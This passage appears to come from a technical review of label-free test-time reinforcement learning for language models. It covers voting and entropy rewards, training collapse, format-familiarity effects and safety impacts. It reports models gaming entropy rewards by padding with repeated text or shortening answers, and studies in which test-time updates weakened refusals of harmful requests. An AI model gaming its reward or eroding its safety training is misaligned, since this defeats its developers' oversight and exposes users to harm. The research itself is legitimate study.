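He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a later study by much of the same group, describe the process as *sharpening*. If p is the probability of the majority answer, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model, a complete update would give

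p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, a probability of 60% rises to 75% and then to 86%, whether or not the answer is right. He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward based on the model's confidence. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems, and from right to wrong on one.

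### Gains and failures

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Zuo and colleagues report before and after TTRL. AIME and AMC are American mathematics contests, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
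| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, short answers | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large on mathematics and small on GPQA-Diamond. The models tested are all small open models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the strongest models of 2026 would gain.

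The smallest model's accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500 and by 17 on the hardest. One weak model, Mistral-Nemo, fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME 2024. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when a model knows too little about the task.

The method also works on AIME 2024, even though the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of questions. They attribute this to 92% of the individual rewards still being correct. When wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the pseudo-label and rightly receive 0. The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal, because when the pseudo-label is wrong, every solution that receives a positive reward is wrong too.

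Wang and colleagues tested TTRL on five small models and six benchmarks, scoring each run at its end rather than at its best point. TTRL finished above the unadapted model in 23 of the 30 cases and below it in four, and three runs collapsed. Their own method updates more cautiously when the votes are divided, and it matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 cases. It does not try to correct a wrong majority, which they think generally cannot be detected without outside information.

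Several successors also change how votes become rewards. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts an answer as correct only if it meets strict consensus criteria, and otherwise uses negative labels to narrow the options. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses questions with several valid answers, where rewarding the most frequent one discourages the other valid ones.

### Confidence as the reward

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, which an essay does not have. Entropy minimisation, the objective of Tent, avoids this. Several groups applied it to reasoning models in 2025. One method, RENT, gives a solution y of |y| tokens the reward

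r(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σ_t H(π(· | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction for each next token. Tent follows the gradient of the entropy directly, whereas RENT samples solutions and reinforces those the model wrote with more certainty. Both assume that confidence goes with correctness.

A model can lower its average entropy per token, and so improve its reward, by repeating text. If a solution has four tokens with an entropy of 1 each, its average is 1. Adding six tokens of repeated text with an entropy of 0.1 each lowers the average to 0.46. This kind of repetition appeared with both entropy rewards that He and colleagues tested. When the reward was instead based on the probability of the whole solution, the model learned to write very short answers, because each added token lowers that probability. At 90% per token, ten tokens have a probability of 35% and a hundred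 tokens about 0.003%.

In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, RENT was much less reliable than voting. It beat the unadapted model in seven of the 30 cases, did worse in 12 and collapsed in 11. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a single learning rate, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Chen and colleagues applied ZeroSiam, their guard against entropy shortcuts, to language-model reasoning and found it more stable than earlier methods.

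### Why collapse depends on the number of questions

He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with majority votes on about 17,000 problems. At first it kept pace with a copy trained on the true answers. Then the share of solutions agreeing with the vote kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In runs of 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and went wrong with 512 or more.

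In image streams, collapse often meant predicting one class for everything. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how something similar can happen across questions. In Ding's model, each of N questions has two possible answers, and the model's score for question i is

z_i = u_i + λv

The parameter u_i affects only that question. The parameter v affects all of them, like a habit of preferring a certain number, and λ is the strength of its influence. Each question supplies only 1/N of the training signal for its own parameter, but all of them feed v. With many questions, each one settles on its own answer slowly, which gives a small shared drift time to grow and push every question to the same answer. The critical number of questions is roughly

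N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F])

where δ is the initial size of the drift. With three samples per question and a probability p for the favoured answer, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), and F\* is its maximum, 0.096. For δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the limit is about 660 questions if p is 0.6 and 3,400 if p is 0.7. Above a p of 0.79 the drift cannot grow at all.

In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The formula ranked training runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse. Ding also tried a bonus for varied answers across the batch, much like the variety term in SHOT. The bonus stopped the drift towards one answer, but another shared drift replaced it and accuracy still suffered.

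Two of the four benchmarks in the table of TTRL results, AIME 2024 with 30 questions and AMC with 83, fall within the range that He and colleagues found stable, and MATH-500 is slightly smaller than the smallest set on which they saw problems. The results therefore do not show that the method would keep working on an endless stream of questions. TTRL can also collapse on small sets. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, two of its three collapses were on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions, with models that had solved less than 1% of them beforehand.

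### New ability or familiarity with the format

A base model, trained only to continue text, may be able to solve a problem but fail to state its answer in the form the test requires. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, correct for this before comparing models. They first train each model on one labelled example to teach it the format, then run majority-vote training (TTRL) on the benchmark's unlabelled questions.

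Without the alignment step, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning beat the base model by an average of 27 points on mathematics benchmarks. The step almost eliminated this gap. It raised one small Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 0.6% to 40.5%, while a version fine-tuned for reasoning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept an advantage even after the step.

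To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel aligned models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves, so the gain came from learning something general about such problems rather than from memorising answers.

On an unfamiliar benchmark of clinical diagnoses, voting alone led a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, and its accuracy ended at 25%. This did not happen when the model started with the single labelled example.

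Other evidence also points to familiarity. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, the smallest model's average answer to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, so some of the gain may come from finishing within the 3,072-token limit. When He and colleagues trained a model on its own wrong majority answers to 32 problems, its scores on two contests still improved. The wrong answers cannot have taught it correct mathematics, so it must have learned something else, such as how to set out a solution. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found surprising successes with inaccurate rewards only where a model already solved the task in some of its attempts.

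Some results are harder to explain by format alone. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after TTRL was more than 20 points higher than that of a majority vote over the original model's answers. A model that had only learned to give its old majority answers reliably could not have done this. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, already trained to reason at length, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, a gain of only about five problems out of 30.

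For base models, then, most of the gain probably comes from familiarity. TTRL also helps the model more consistently reach answers it used to find only sometimes, and what it learns on one question can help with another. The procedure doesn't supply facts or methods beyond the model's reach, so "new ability" is a fair description only if it includes doing reliably what the model could already do occasionally.

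### Worked examples and program checkers

Each puzzle in the ARC benchmark gives several input grids with their correct output grids, and the solver must produce the output for a new input grid. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues improved a language model's results by training it on each puzzle's examples. This is test-time training, but it is not label-free, because the example outputs are labels.

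The other line of work uses feedback from a checker. A program can run code against tests, a proof assistant can verify a proof, and a few numerical evaluations can test a proposed integral. He and colleagues call such methods unsupervised because no person supplies the answers, but they classify the feedback as an *external* reward. Unlike a vote, a checker that counted fence posts would reject the answer 10 however many solutions agreed on it.

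One of their experiments is a borderline case of adaptation without labels or rewards. In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Letting the model judge its own solutions worked much better than an entropy reward, and although the judgements became less accurate around step 200, they recovered. The model still supplied its own feedback, but checking a solution is easier than finding one. Voting lacks this advantage, and Wang and Heckel note that it suits code badly because agreement between programs is a poor sign of correctness.

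### Whether hard questions are a distribution shift

Zuo and colleagues describe TTRL as improving performance on distribution-shifted inputs. The test questions arguably count as shifted because they are harder than the training data and have new features. An unfamiliar answer format is also a shift in the ordinary sense, since the base model has the knowledge but has to use it in an unusual form, like a classifier given foggy images. Wang and Heckel's results suggest that such mismatches are common.

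In their 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues instead treat adaptation to shift as a special case of test-time learning, which can also make a model more capable when robustness is not the problem. Test-time training layers are an example, because they update on every text, familiar or not, in order to remember it. TTRL also works without a shift. Qwen2.5-Math, which was built for mathematics, gained more from TTRL on mathematics problems than on science questions. A method that repaired shifts would be expected to help least on the material closest to a model's training.

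The part of the gain that comes from format is best seen as adaptation to a shift, and the rest as extra practice. None of these studies varied how unfamiliar the questions were while keeping their difficulty the same, which would be needed to separate the two properly.

### Effects on safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and updates after deployment can alter that behaviour. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) applied TTRL to five small models using mathematics questions and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from three collections. The compliance rate changed by at most 6 points in 14 of the 15 comparisons and fell by 30 points in the other.

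Adding 50 harmless instructions to the mathematics questions had a clearer effect. On one collection of harmful requests, compliance rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 4% to 20%. All five models were also less accurate at mathematics than after TTRL on mathematics alone. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions also makes it more likely to follow harmful ones.

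Updates that don't use voting can also weaken refusals. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) trained models for a few steps on next-token prediction, using only the prompt. The share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled at least once in ten tries rose from 4% to 17% on average, although the two largest models barely changed.
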